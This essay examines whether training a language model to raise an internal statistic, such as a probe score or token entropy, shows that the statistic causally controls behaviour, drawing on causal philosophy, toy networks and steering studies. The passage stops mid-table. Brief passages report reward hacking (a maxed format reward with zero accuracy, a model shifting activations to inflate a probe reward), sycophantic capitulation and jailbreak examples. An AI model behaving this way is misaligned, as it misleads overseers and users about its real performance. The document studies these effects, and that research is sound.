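# Whether optimising a measured internal statistic establishes causal control of model behaviour

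## What is optimised, and what is inferred from it?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Researchers can read other numbers from the network while it runs, such as how concentrated the probabilities are on a single token, or how closely an internal pattern resembles the one that usually accompanies correct answers. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such networks, has mostly used these numbers to describe and monitor models. Some researchers now use them as training targets, adjusting the network to raise or lower a number and then checking whether the network's behaviour changes. A change in both doesn't establish that the number causally controls the behaviour, and the main difficulty is saying what further evidence would.

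### Weights, activations and probes

A network's weights are the parameters learned during training, and they stay the same for every input once training stops. Its activations are the values it computes from those weights for a particular input, so they change when the input does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that carry out an algorithm, which transforms the activations step by step into an output.

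The steps happen in layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

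Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. The attention component (Attn) moves information between positions in the text, and the MLP transforms the information at each position. After the last layer, an output step converts the stream into one raw score per token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Because layers only add to the stream, information added by an early layer can still be there at the end even if no later layer used it.

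A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the activations of a network they leave untouched. It has the form

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from fitting labelled examples and $g$ turns the raw score into a prediction, such as a probability. To build a probe for correctness, one would run the model on a few thousand sums, save $h_\ell$ at the end of each, label each one right or wrong, and fit. For a yes-or-no property $W$ amounts to a single direction $w$ in the space of activations, and the probe's score depends on how far the activation lies along it. Barez and colleagues are firm about what a good probe shows: the information is present in the activations. Whether the network's later computation uses that information is a separate matter.

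### Training on a number

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower task. It often uses example answers and makes the model's output more like them. Reinforcement learning needs only a reward, which is a single number for each response. The model generates responses, a function scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring responses more probable. In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 when the answer matches the answer key and 0 when it doesn't. The algorithm works the same way when the reward is unrelated to the answer key, including when it is computed from the model itself.

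The statistic, S, is any number a researcher can compute from a model's activations or output probabilities. The behaviour, Y, is what the model does that the researcher hopes to change, and it is measured without using S. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project report by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), S was a probe's estimate of whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle, and Y was the share of puzzles the model solved, as measured by an exact checking program.

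Token certainty is another. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, measured it through entropy, which for the probability distribution $p_t$ at token $t$ is

$$H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v),$$

summed over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is about 0.69; at 99 to 1 it is about 0.06. They averaged this over all the tokens of a response, put a minus sign in front, and used the result as the whole reward. Y was accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks.

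A layer's preference for one answer over another can serve as well, and the usual instrument for it is the logit lens. It takes the residual stream after some middle layer and sends it straight to the output step, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$P^{(\ell)}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)_X.$$

$W_U$ is the model's own output matrix, norm is its final rescaling, and $X$ is the token of interest. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same lens to measure a preference between two options. "Preference" here means only the sign and size of the difference between the logits of the two answer letters. The paper measured this difference but did not use it as a reward, though a trainer could.

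### Where the number comes from

Token certainty is measured at the model's output, whereas a probe score or a middle layer's preference is measured inside the model. When S is internal, it can change without changing the output, because later layers may not use it or may reverse it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example from a 28-layer model that was prompted not to use a certain word. In the runs where the model obeyed, the lens probability of the forbidden word rose until about layer 25 and then fell, so a prediction based on S at layer 25 would have been wrong.

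With an output statistic, the worry is close to the opposite. The model samples its text from the same probabilities that S summarises, so S and Y are not really separate things whose causal link is in question. Even so, S can change without changing Y. Doubling all the logits raises certainty at every step where the probabilities were uneven, but the most probable token stays the same. A model that always outputs its top token would therefore write the same text as before and get the same number of answers right.

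What S measures also depends on whose activations the probe reads. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to train a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own false statements, but they computed the rewards by passing its text through a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which trains a model to write practice tasks, uses the same arrangement so that the model in training can't raise its reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads. In both cases, S is a score of the model's text. When it rises, the text has changed, but the trained model's own activations may or may not have moved along the probe's direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy, by contrast, probed the activations of the model they were training.

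### Two ways of moving S

Training moves S by changing weights. Steering moves it by changing activations while the model runs, with the weights as they were:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If S is the raw score of a linear probe with direction $w$ at that layer, steering raises it by exactly $\alpha\, w\cdot v$. That much is arithmetic, and the only open question is whether Y follows. Nothing before layer $\ell$ has changed on that pass, so whatever happens to the output happened because of the added vector.

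The experimenter sets the goal of increasing an internal statistic S, and the training algorithm finds some change to the weights that achieves it, possibly across every layer. Both S and the model's behaviour Y depend on these weights, so one update can change both without either affecting the other.

In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) call a steering vector that changes a model's behaviour a "control handle". The change doesn't show that the model uses that direction to produce the behaviour when it isn't steered. The vector may carry several concepts at once, or act through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

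### Four claims

Suppose a developer wants a quiz assistant to sound certain. S is the probability the model gives assertive openings ("It is") over hedged ones ("It may be"), and Y is the share of questions it gets right. After training, four things might be true.

The weakest claim is *movement*, that S can be moved, but even this can fail. Reinforcement learning works from differences between rewards, and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* points out that a probe can classify held-out examples well and still give nearly the same score to everything the current model writes, which leaves almost no training signal. For the quiz assistant, movement should be easy. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) described how to teach a model to word its certainty by fine-tuning it on answers that another model wrote at five levels of confidence. The paper matched the levels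 to the model's measured uncertainty, but a careless developer could label everything "high".

*Co-movement* means that Y moved when S was trained. S can move without Y moving. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may change its answer from "It may be Sydney" to "It is Sydney" and still be wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Wording and underlying probability are already only loosely connected in existing models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the confidence a model states can rise and fall with its internal probabilities while remaining systematically too high. The same gap occurs with rewards unrelated to internals. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a common complaint in which the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at exactly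 zero.

To say that S mediates Y is to say that a cause changes Y by changing S. In this case, the claim is that training changed accuracy by making the wording more assertive. Assertiveness and accuracy can rise together without mediation. For example, the training answers might have been short as well as assertive, and accuracy might have risen because the assistant stopped digressing before it answered. Putting the hedges back into the trained model's answers would then leave accuracy unchanged. Token certainty might also rise with reward without causing the increase. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that first-token entropy fell steadily under ordinary reinforcement learning, so certainty rose along with reward even though the training did not target certainty. Certainty may still contribute to the higher reward, but both would be expected to rise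 whether or not it does.

Another possible inference is that training on S gives dependable control of Y. Suppose assertive wording does help, because an answer that opens with "It is" has to name something, and the assistant used to decline questions it could have got right. Then S is a mediator. But once the assistant has stopped declining those questions, more training on S either has no benefit or teaches it to assert answers to unanswerable questions. S can therefore be a mediator over one range without giving dependable control over a wider one. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) raises this worry about entropy. Text with very low entropy is often stuck in a repetitive loop, so rewarding low entropy alone risks driving the model into such loops.

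The order isn't strict at the top, because training on S might reliably change Y without acting through S. The developer would then have control without mediation.

### The inference, premise by premise

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Claims on the lowest rung are about whether A is associated with B, those on the middle rung are about whether changing A changes B, and those on the top rung are about whether B would have been different in a particular case had A been different. Evidence for a claim on one rung isn't enough to establish a claim on the next. Training on the statistic S provides middle-rung evidence, but the experimenter changed the training objective, so the evidence directly shows only that rewarding S changed the behaviour Y. Concluding that S itself changed Y requires further assumptions.

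In a separate paper, *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) say that researchers seldom write those assumptions down, and ask authors to list the conditions under which a causal claim would follow from their data and to test at least one. Their evidence about current practice is thin. None of the ten papers they audited had a section on such conditions, but they picked the ten by hand. Coders found no such section in a further thirty papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, where it would not show. In a pilot covering 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, and attributed this more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings. The case for listing assumptions doesn't depend on these counts, because readers can't check unstated assumptions.

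For the inference from "we trained S and Y changed" to "S controls Y", the list runs as follows.

1. Training moved S in the intended direction.
2. S still measures after training what it measured before.
3. Y moved too, on a measurement that makes no use of S.
4. Y would not have moved in the same way under otherwise identical training that did not target S.
5. Changing S alone, with the rest of the network held fixed, changes Y.
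6. The change in Y during training passed through the change in S, and not through other effects of the same weight updates.
7. The relation holds on other inputs, in other training runs and under stronger optimisation.

Premise 1 is the movement claim, and premise 3 adds co-movement. Mediation requires premises 1 to 6, and dependable control through S requires all seven.

The careful experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues addresses some of the premises on this list. With low entropy as the only reward, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 42.3% to 51.8% on a set of 83 competition problems, and from 90.6% to 91.1% on grade-school word problems. Accuracy and certainty rose together during training, which they took as support for their hypothesis. These results cover premises 1 and 3. They also trained models on a reward for formatting alone and on random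 rewards, which bears on premise 4. For premise 7, they tested several model families, but on every benchmark except the grade-school one they trained and tested on the same questions (without using the answers). All these comparisons are between trained models, and none changes certainty while holding the rest of the network fixed, so only the correlation supports premises 5 and 6. The claim that certainty controls accuracy depends on those two premises, though their main claim, that the method improves accuracy, does not.

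## Why does training a model to move a statistic not isolate the statistic's effect?

A statistic S controls a behaviour Y if changing S would change Y with everything else that affects Y held fixed. Training does not hold everything else fixed, because the weights it changes usually help produce both S and Y.

### What counts as an intervention

Many scientists hold that if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way will change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to show why it is hard to say what "the right way" is. Low air pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings storms, so low readings predict storms, but pushing the needle down does not start one. Suppose an experimenter checks the air pressure and pushes the needle down only when the pressure is low. Storms will still follow her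 low readings, and she may wrongly conclude that the needle causes them.

Another example from the same entry is closer to training. An experimenter gives patients a drug that does nothing for their illness, but being given the drug speeds up their recovery through a placebo effect.

The philosopher James Woodward set out conditions that exclude both mistakes in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003). In the encyclopedia's version, an intervention I on X with respect to Y has to satisfy four of them:

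1. I alone fixes the value of X, which cuts X off from its usual causes.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that misses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route that misses X is also a cause of I.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The placebo case breaks condition 2, and the experimenter who checks the air pressure breaks condition 3.

Pearl, a computer scientist, expresses much the same idea in equations. His models give each variable an equation $X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$, where $Pa_i$ stands for its direct causes and $U_i$ for everything the model leaves out. To intervene on a variable, one deletes its equation, writes $X_i = x$ in its place, and leaves all the other equations alone. The notation for this is $do(X_i = x)$. For the barometer,

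$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{reading low}) \neq P(\text{storm}), \qquad P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{reading low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

The effect on Y of changing X from $x'$ to $x$ is then a difference between two interventions,

$$E[Y \mid do(X=x), B] - E[Y \mid do(X=x'), B],$$

where $B$ stands for the background circumstances. The formula needs $B$ because the same change in X can matter more or less depending on what the other causes of Y are doing.

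For a linear probe, an experimenter can come close to carrying out $do(S = s)$. If the raw score is $w \cdot h$, the edit

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{s - w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

sets it to exactly $s$ whatever the prompt. Ordinary steering is looser, since it adds the same amount on every prompt and the score goes on varying with the prompt as before.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs of Pearl's ladder with a model's refusal of harmful requests. If the activations $h$ at a layer predict refusal $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, she can claim that editing there changes refusal on the prompts she tried. She can't yet claim that she has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts written to get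 round refusal). At the top rung, the question is what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. The answer applies only to that run unless she makes further assumptions.

The middle rung of the causal ladder, intervention, treats changing a model's weights, $do(\theta = \theta')$, separately from changing a feature or direction inside the model, $do(h = h')$. An experimenter who trains a model to raise a refusal probe's score changes the weights, and so learns about $p(y \mid do(\theta = \theta'))$. The claim that the score controls refusal is about $p(y \mid do(h = h'))$, which involves intervening on a different variable.

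### What a weight update changes

Suppose a trainer has a probe at layer 20 of a 28-layer model and raises its score by adjusting the weights in layers 1 to 20. Those layers produce the whole residual stream at layer 20, and the probe measures only one of its thousands of directions. The update will also shift some of the other directions, which later layers can use. It can therefore affect Y through those directions as well as through S.

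Reinforcement learning also changes layers 21 to 28, because all 28 layers contribute to the probabilities of the responses it rewards. On a fixed text, these later layers have no influence on a score read at layer 20.

Training also fails the requirement that the intervention alone determine S, since S still depends on the prompt after training. This failure is less serious because, if the experimenter tests the old and new models on the same prompts, differences between prompts can't account for the average change.

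Other factors can influence the choice of update, depending on how the experimenter works. Training runs usually save copies of the model along the way. If a researcher keeps the copy with the best accuracy and then reports that S is high in it, accuracy has influenced which update was chosen, so the result doesn't show that raising S improved accuracy.

Pearl's definition also requires all the other equations to stay as they were, including the one that turns S into Y. Suppose that equation is $y = kS$, where $k$ is a weight in a later layer. If training raises S from 1 to 2 and also lowers $k$ from 3 to 1, then $y$ falls from 3 to 2. Raising S by hand would increase $y$ in both the old model and the new one, so the training result has the wrong sign for both.

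Editing activations causes a milder form of this problem, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Joshi and colleagues caution that patching (copying activations in from another run) and steering also change how the rest of the network processes the edited variable, so the result can depend on where the patch came from or how strong the steering was. A large steering vector may also push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use.

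### One gradient step

How much Y moves when a trainer pushes on S can be worked out for a small step. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together. The gradient $\nabla S$ lists how sensitive S is to each of them, and training takes a step of size $e$ along it:

$$\theta' = \theta + e\,\nabla S.$$

For any small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, Y changes by about $\nabla Y \cdot \Delta\theta$, and likewise for S. Putting in $\Delta\theta = e\,\nabla S$ gives

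$$\Delta S \approx e\,\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta Y \approx e\,\nabla S\cdot\nabla Y = e\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta_i}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Each weight contributes the product of two sensitivities, that of the statistic S to the weight and that of the behaviour Y to the weight, so a weight that affects only one of them contributes nothing. The sum of these products measures how far S and Y depend on the same weights in the same direction. It does not depend on whether the network uses S to produce Y.

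The formula is also symmetric, because a step of the same size along the gradient of Y would move S by $e\,\nabla Y\cdot\nabla S$, which is the same number. Causal effects don't have this symmetry. A change in air pressure moves a barometer's needle, but moving the needle doesn't change the air pressure. The formula therefore can't be measuring the effect of S on Y.

A network with three weights is enough to show this. Let the hidden values be

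$$h_1 = w + u, \qquad h_2 = w + v,$$

and let the output be $y = h_1$ and the statistic $S = h_2$. The output never reads $h_2$. In the order $(w, u, v)$, the gradient of S is $(1, 0, 1)$ and the gradient of $y$ is $(1, 1, 0)$, so their inner product is 1. A step of 0.1 on S adds 0.1 to $w$ and 0.1 to $v$. S rises by 0.2, and $y$ rises by 0.1 because it shares $w$.

| Change to the network | Change in S | Change in y |
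|---|---|---|
| Gradient step of 0.1 on S, all weights | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Gradient step of 0.1 on S, training v alone | +0.1 | 0 |
| Writing 0.2 directly into h2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Gradient step of 0.1 on y, all weights | +0.1 | +0.2 |

The top row shows only that the statistic and the behaviour both went up under training. Training $v$ alone, or writing to $h_2$, shows that the behaviour does not depend on the statistic.

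The opposite error is also possible. Keep $S = h_2 = w + v$, but let $h_1 = u - 2w$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$. The output now depends on S, so adding 0.2 to $h_2$ alone adds 0.2 to $y$. The training step also raises $h_2$ by 0.2, but it does so partly by adding 0.1 to $w$, which lowers $h_1$ by 0.2 and leaves $y$ unchanged. So a training run in which S moves and Y doesn't is weak evidence that S has no effect on Y.

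Longer training doesn't settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a pair of equation systems that fit the same observations and disagree about interventions, and they carry over to this case. Let $t$ be the amount of training, and suppose

$$S = at, \qquad Y = bt + cS,$$

so that $c$ is the effect of S on Y and $b$ covers every route that misses S. Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Y = (b + ac)\,t$. The experimenter can measure how fast S rises, which is $a$, and how fast Y rises, which is $b + ac$. Dividing one by the other gives

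$$\frac{\Delta Y}{\Delta S} = c + \frac{b}{a},$$

which equals the effect of S only if $b$ is zero. The three-weight network has $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the ratio is 0.5. A different network with $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$ would produce the same two rising lines at every value of $t$. The joint rise in accuracy and certainty that Prabhudesai and colleagues found would fit either network.

These formulas are approximations that hold for small steps, and a full training run adds up thousands of steps while the gradients keep changing. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's step, which multiplies each term of the sum by a positive factor unrelated to mediation. The formulas also require Y to vary smoothly with the weights. The expected share of problems solved does so when the model samples its answers, but accuracy changes in jumps if the model always outputs its top token.

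The inner product of the gradients of S and Y still gives some information. In a model with a billion weights, two unrelated gradients would have a cosine of around 0.00003. If a small push on S moves Y by much more than a cosine that small would produce, S and Y probably depend on the same parts of the model. That could be because S drives Y or because some third quantity affects both.

### Several ways to raise the same number

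Even if training affects behaviour only through the statistic S, "raise S" may not describe a single change. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) give an invented example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Researchers find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Diets differ in how much of each they remove, so experiments with different diets get different results.

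In the example, HDL and LDL are each either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. So setting total cholesterol to medium has no definite effect on heart disease. It can put a person's risk well below the population rate of about 0.48 or well above it. Among people observed to have medium cholesterol, the rate would be about 0.61, which neither way of setting it reproduces.

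A randomised trial would test one drug, which would shift HDL and LDL in a particular proportion, and would give a single estimate of the effect. Spirtes and Scheines consider that estimate misleading, because nothing in the trial would show that another drug could have had the opposite effect. They prefer reporting the whole range of possible effects, or admitting that the effect can't be determined.

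Different changes to a model's probabilities can produce the same token certainty but different behaviour. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between two one-token answers to a problem, "12", which is right, and "15", which is wrong. Training can lower its entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 by shifting these probabilities to 90% and 10%, or to 10% and 90%. The entropy is the same in both cases, but a model that samples its answer will be right 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second.

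Rewarding low entropy tends to push probability toward whichever token is already ahead, whether or not it is right. Suppose every problem has two candidate tokens, one of them right, and training raises the leading token's probability from 60% to 90%, so that entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.33 nats. If the leading token is right on 70% of the problems, accuracy rises from 54% to 66%. If it is right on only 30%, accuracy falls from 46% to 34%. Entropy falls by the same amount in both cases, but whether accuracy rises or falls depends on how often the leading token was right before training.

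Averaging a statistic over a long response gives training more ways to move it. A response of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 has a total entropy of 50. Adding 25 tokens of boilerplate that the model predicts with certainty lowers the average to 0.4 without changing the reasoning. Making the model more certain at the one token where it picks an operation would lower the average only slightly, but could determine whether the answer is right.

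A target probe score also leaves open how the activations change. Any change $\Delta h$ with $w \cdot \Delta h = 1$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector, raises the raw score by 1. In a space of thousands of dimensions, there are infinitely many such changes, and later layers may treat them very differently. Steering has the same ambiguity, because the experimenter still has to choose a vector, but she chooses it explicitly and another researcher can use the same one. In a training run, the change depends on the gradient, the data and the optimiser, so a different dataset could produce a different change.

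### Wholes and their parts

Researchers can't remove the ambiguity by changing S alone, because S is computed from other values in the network and can't change unless at least some of them do. For example, average entropy can't fall unless some token probabilities change.

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) study a biological example of this situation, the Mimosa plant, which moves its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. On the usual view among philosophers of mechanism, these events make up the leaf movement rather than cause it, just as the entropies of single tokens make up the average.

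The movement can't change unless something in the cells changes, so anything that changes the movement, such as a touch, also changes the cells, and not by way of the movement. The touch is therefore a common cause of both, though it might look like an intervention on the movement. Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention "fat-handed" if it influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths, and they prove that under Woodward's original conditions nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts. Intervening on the parts with respect to the whole isn't ruled out, since parts can often change without the whole changing.

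In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that critics had made mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should hold fixed when one variable depends on others without being their effect. Under his amended conditions, as Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct them, an intervention on X may also act through the things that make X up.

With that amendment, the fifth premise listed earlier requires changing S while holding fixed everything in the network that is not used to compute S. Lowering entropy by shifting token probabilities is then a legitimate intervention on entropy, although an ambiguous one. The training step in the three-weight network still does not meet the premise, because it also changed $h_1$, which is not part of S.

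The amendment creates a problem that matters most for output statistics. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that once fat-handed interventions are allowed, manipulation should produce the same correlations whether the cell events make up the Mimosa's movement or the touch merely affects both. They propose searching for a cause of the movement that doesn't affect the cells. If a long search finds none, the best explanation is that the movement consists of what the cells do, though a later discovery could overturn it.

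Swapping the probabilities a model assigns to "12" and "15" changes its accuracy but not its entropy, which measures its certainty, so accuracy is not made up of entropy. Both are summaries of the same token probabilities, and training on either one changes those probabilities directly.

### When a training run can still be evidence

Defenders of training experiments can argue that although a weight update is a poor intervention on S, the experimenter can measure or block the other routes by which it affects Y, and the remaining change in Y is then some evidence about S. Drug trials handle placebo effects in a similar way. Researchers give a comparison group an inert pill, measure how much recovery comes from taking any pill at all, and attribute only the remainder to the drug.

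I think this reply is correct and works better for networks than for patients. An experimenter can copy a model exactly, run it twice on the same prompt and record every activation. But she also needs a complete list of the side routes.

In the earlier example, $h_1 = w + u$, $h_2 = w + v$ and $S = h_2$. Suppose the output is now $y = h_1 + k h_2$, where the experimenter doesn't know $k$. An ordinary step of 0.1 on $S$ raises $y$ by $0.1 + 0.2k$. In the measuring approach, she records that $h_1$ rose by 0.1. If she knows from a separate test that $y$ changes one for one with $h_1$, she can subtract 0.1 from the rise in $y$ and solve for $k$.

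To block the route instead, she removes from the gradient of S whatever part of it would move $h_1$:

$$g = \nabla S - \frac{\nabla S\cdot\nabla h_1}{\lVert\nabla h_1\rVert^2}\,\nabla h_1 = (0.5,\,-0.5,\,1).$$

A step of 0.1 along $g$ raises $w$ by 0.05, lowers $u$ by 0.05 and raises $v$ by 0.1. This leaves $h_1$ unchanged, raises S by 0.15 and changes $y$ by $0.15k$, so any change in $y$ came through S.

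With a real model, a sensible first step is to freeze all the layers after the one the probe reads. Those later layers compute only from the residual stream they receive, so any effect of training must pass through the activations at the probed layer, across all token positions. This leaves fewer side routes, but still many. If the stream holds 4,000 numbers at each position, the probe's direction accounts for one dimension and the side routes have the other 3,999. Recording how those dimensions changed is easy, but working out what each change did to Y is much harder. Even if a correction like the one above keeps a side variable's average steady over many prompts, the variable can still change on individual prompts.

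The choice of which variables to hold fixed also needs care. If S improves accuracy by making the model write out more steps, then holding the number of steps fixed would hide a real effect. For this reason, Woodward's conditions exempt variables on the path from S to Y. A supposed side variable may also be the behaviour itself. In the original example, $y = h_1$, so holding $h_1$ fixed would have guaranteed that $y$ did not change, making the test uninformative.

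An experimenter could block every other route by freezing all the existing weights and training a single new number $\beta$, which adds $\beta w$ to the residual stream at the probe's layer, where $w$ is the probe's direction. The update can then affect the output only through that direction. But this is steering with a learned strength, so training $\beta$ supports the causal argument no better than choosing it by hand would.

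The ambiguity of S itself remains, but the defender can point to a second version of the cholesterol example. Spirtes and Scheines change the probabilities so that medium total cholesterol gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease whether HDL or LDL is the high one. The total now has a definite effect, however it is brought about. In the data, once a person's total is known, knowing how it divides into HDL and LDL does not improve the prediction of heart disease.

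An experimenter can compare a model's responses that have equal average entropy and check whether it matters which tokens the model is certain about. If it does, certainty has no single effect. Even if it doesn't seem to matter, training several models to the same value of the statistic S in different ways would be a stronger check, since responses from one model may not vary enough to reveal a difference.

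The result of either check holds only for the behaviour measured. In the revised cholesterol example, HDL also causes another illness, which has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting total cholesterol to medium has the same effect on heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol went up, but its effect on the other illness depends on which kind it was.

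## Does a statistic that predicts behaviour also drive it?

A probe can predict a model's behaviour from information that later layers ignore. An experimenter can check for this before any training by steering along the probe's direction. This tests premise 5, that changing S alone changes Y.

### Steering against random directions

Any large push disturbs a network, so a change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the chosen direction matters. Experimenters therefore also push along random directions, at the same layer and by the same amount. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, gives formulas for the comparison. The answer score $s(x)$ for a prompt $x$ is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The effect of steering with strength $\alpha$ along the probe's direction, scaled to length one, is the average change in the score,

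$$e(\alpha) = E\big[s(x^{(\alpha)}) - s(x^{(0)})\big],$$

where $x^{(\alpha)}$ stands for the run with the push and $x^{(0)}$ for the run without it. The effects of many random pushes form a null distribution, which shows how far the score moves when the direction has nothing to do with the probe. Its mean and standard deviation give

$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}.$$

If random pushes move the score by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a push along the probe's direction moves it by 0.03, then $z$ is 1 and the probe's direction doesn't stand out from random ones. Xun counts any $z$ between −2 and 2 as null.

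*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) notes that a random vector in a space of 2,048 dimensions is almost at right angles to the direction under test. Such a vector can still change behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the share of a model's outputs in the category of interest by 6.6 points at one strength and by 7.8 points at double that strength. The probe's direction moved the share much further, by about 34 points up or 25 down relative to the random push at the higher strength. But the study used only one random direction, so it had no null distribution to compare with.

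Ablation tests whether behaviour changes when the model loses a direction. It subtracts the part of the activation that lies along a unit vector $v$:

$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot v)\,v.$$

A random direction is a weaker control here, because activations usually have only a small component along it, so ablating it removes little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both text and images, and took $v$ to be the difference between the average representations of the two. They added controls that remove as much of the activation as ablating $v$ does. In Chameleon-7B, ablating $v$ lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles written in words by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6. None of 101 random directions produced as large a gap between the two changes. In the comparison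 with matched controls, the gap was 15.2 points for $v$ and averaged −1.9 for the controls.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) also reports a causal effect, for a truth direction found by a probe. Ablating this direction changed a model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, whereas ablating random features changed it on 0.7%.

### Readable early, seldom steerable

Xun applied the steering test to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints. Its four types of task differed in what might stop the model from giving the target answer, such as misleading cues or a strong prior preference for another answer.

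The study uses AUROC to measure how well a probe reads the target variable. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes reached at least 0.990 at every model size by training step 1,000 of 143,000. The models' own answer scores took much longer to become informative. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC began at 0.524 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

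The effect of steering fell within the null range in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, pushing toward the answer lowered the answer score. The only positive result came from the largest model at step 8,000, with a $z$ of 2.49, and it had disappeared by step 16,000. If the null distribution is roughly normal, about two of 48 results would fall outside the null range by chance, one of them positive. The single positive result is therefore almost no evidence that steering raises the answer score. Four negative results so close together in training are harder to attribute to chance.

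The null results are less informative for the largest models. No push of unit strength changed the answer score by more than 0.016 anywhere in the study, while the median random push changed it by 0.029 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 in the 12-billion one. Noise of that size would have hidden an effect as large as any in the study. Xun replies that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which is evidence against the push simply being too weak. A replication on OLMo-2, another open model family, supported the same conclusion with smaller effects, but it covered only two sizes, and Xun rated it "weak" under rules fixed in advance.

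Xun also argues from the ratio $e(1)/C$ that the models come to use the probe's direction less and less, but the ratio doesn't support that conclusion. Here $C$ is the natural size of the component along the direction. It grew by up to 57 times during training, and $e(1)/C$ was at most 0.11% at the final checkpoint of the three largest models. If each unit of the component changes the answer score by a constant $e$, the component contributes about $eC$, which grows with $C$ even as $e/C$ shrinks. The data do support the simpler claim that the direction had little effect at any stage.

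The paper's conclusion applies only to pushing activations in a fixed model. It treats editing weights as a separate question, whether a model can be changed, and says its null results "do not speak against" doing so. A trainer who rewarded one of these probe scores might therefore see behaviour improve through shared weights, as in the three-weight network of the previous section. If steering has no effect but training on the same statistic succeeds, shared weights become a more likely explanation. However, training can also change how later layers respond to the direction, so the experimenter would need to steer the trained model as well.

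### How the choice of probe affects the result

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied what happens when a model answers a trivia question correctly and the user then objects. In eight models, they looked for a direction that separates cases where the model switches to a wrong answer from cases where it holds firm, comparing only cases from the same question. They decided beforehand to treat a direction as usable only if its AUROC on held-out questions reached 0.70 and beat a threshold computed from shuffled labels. They ablated the direction in three of the models.

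| Model | AUROC | Change in switching rate, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
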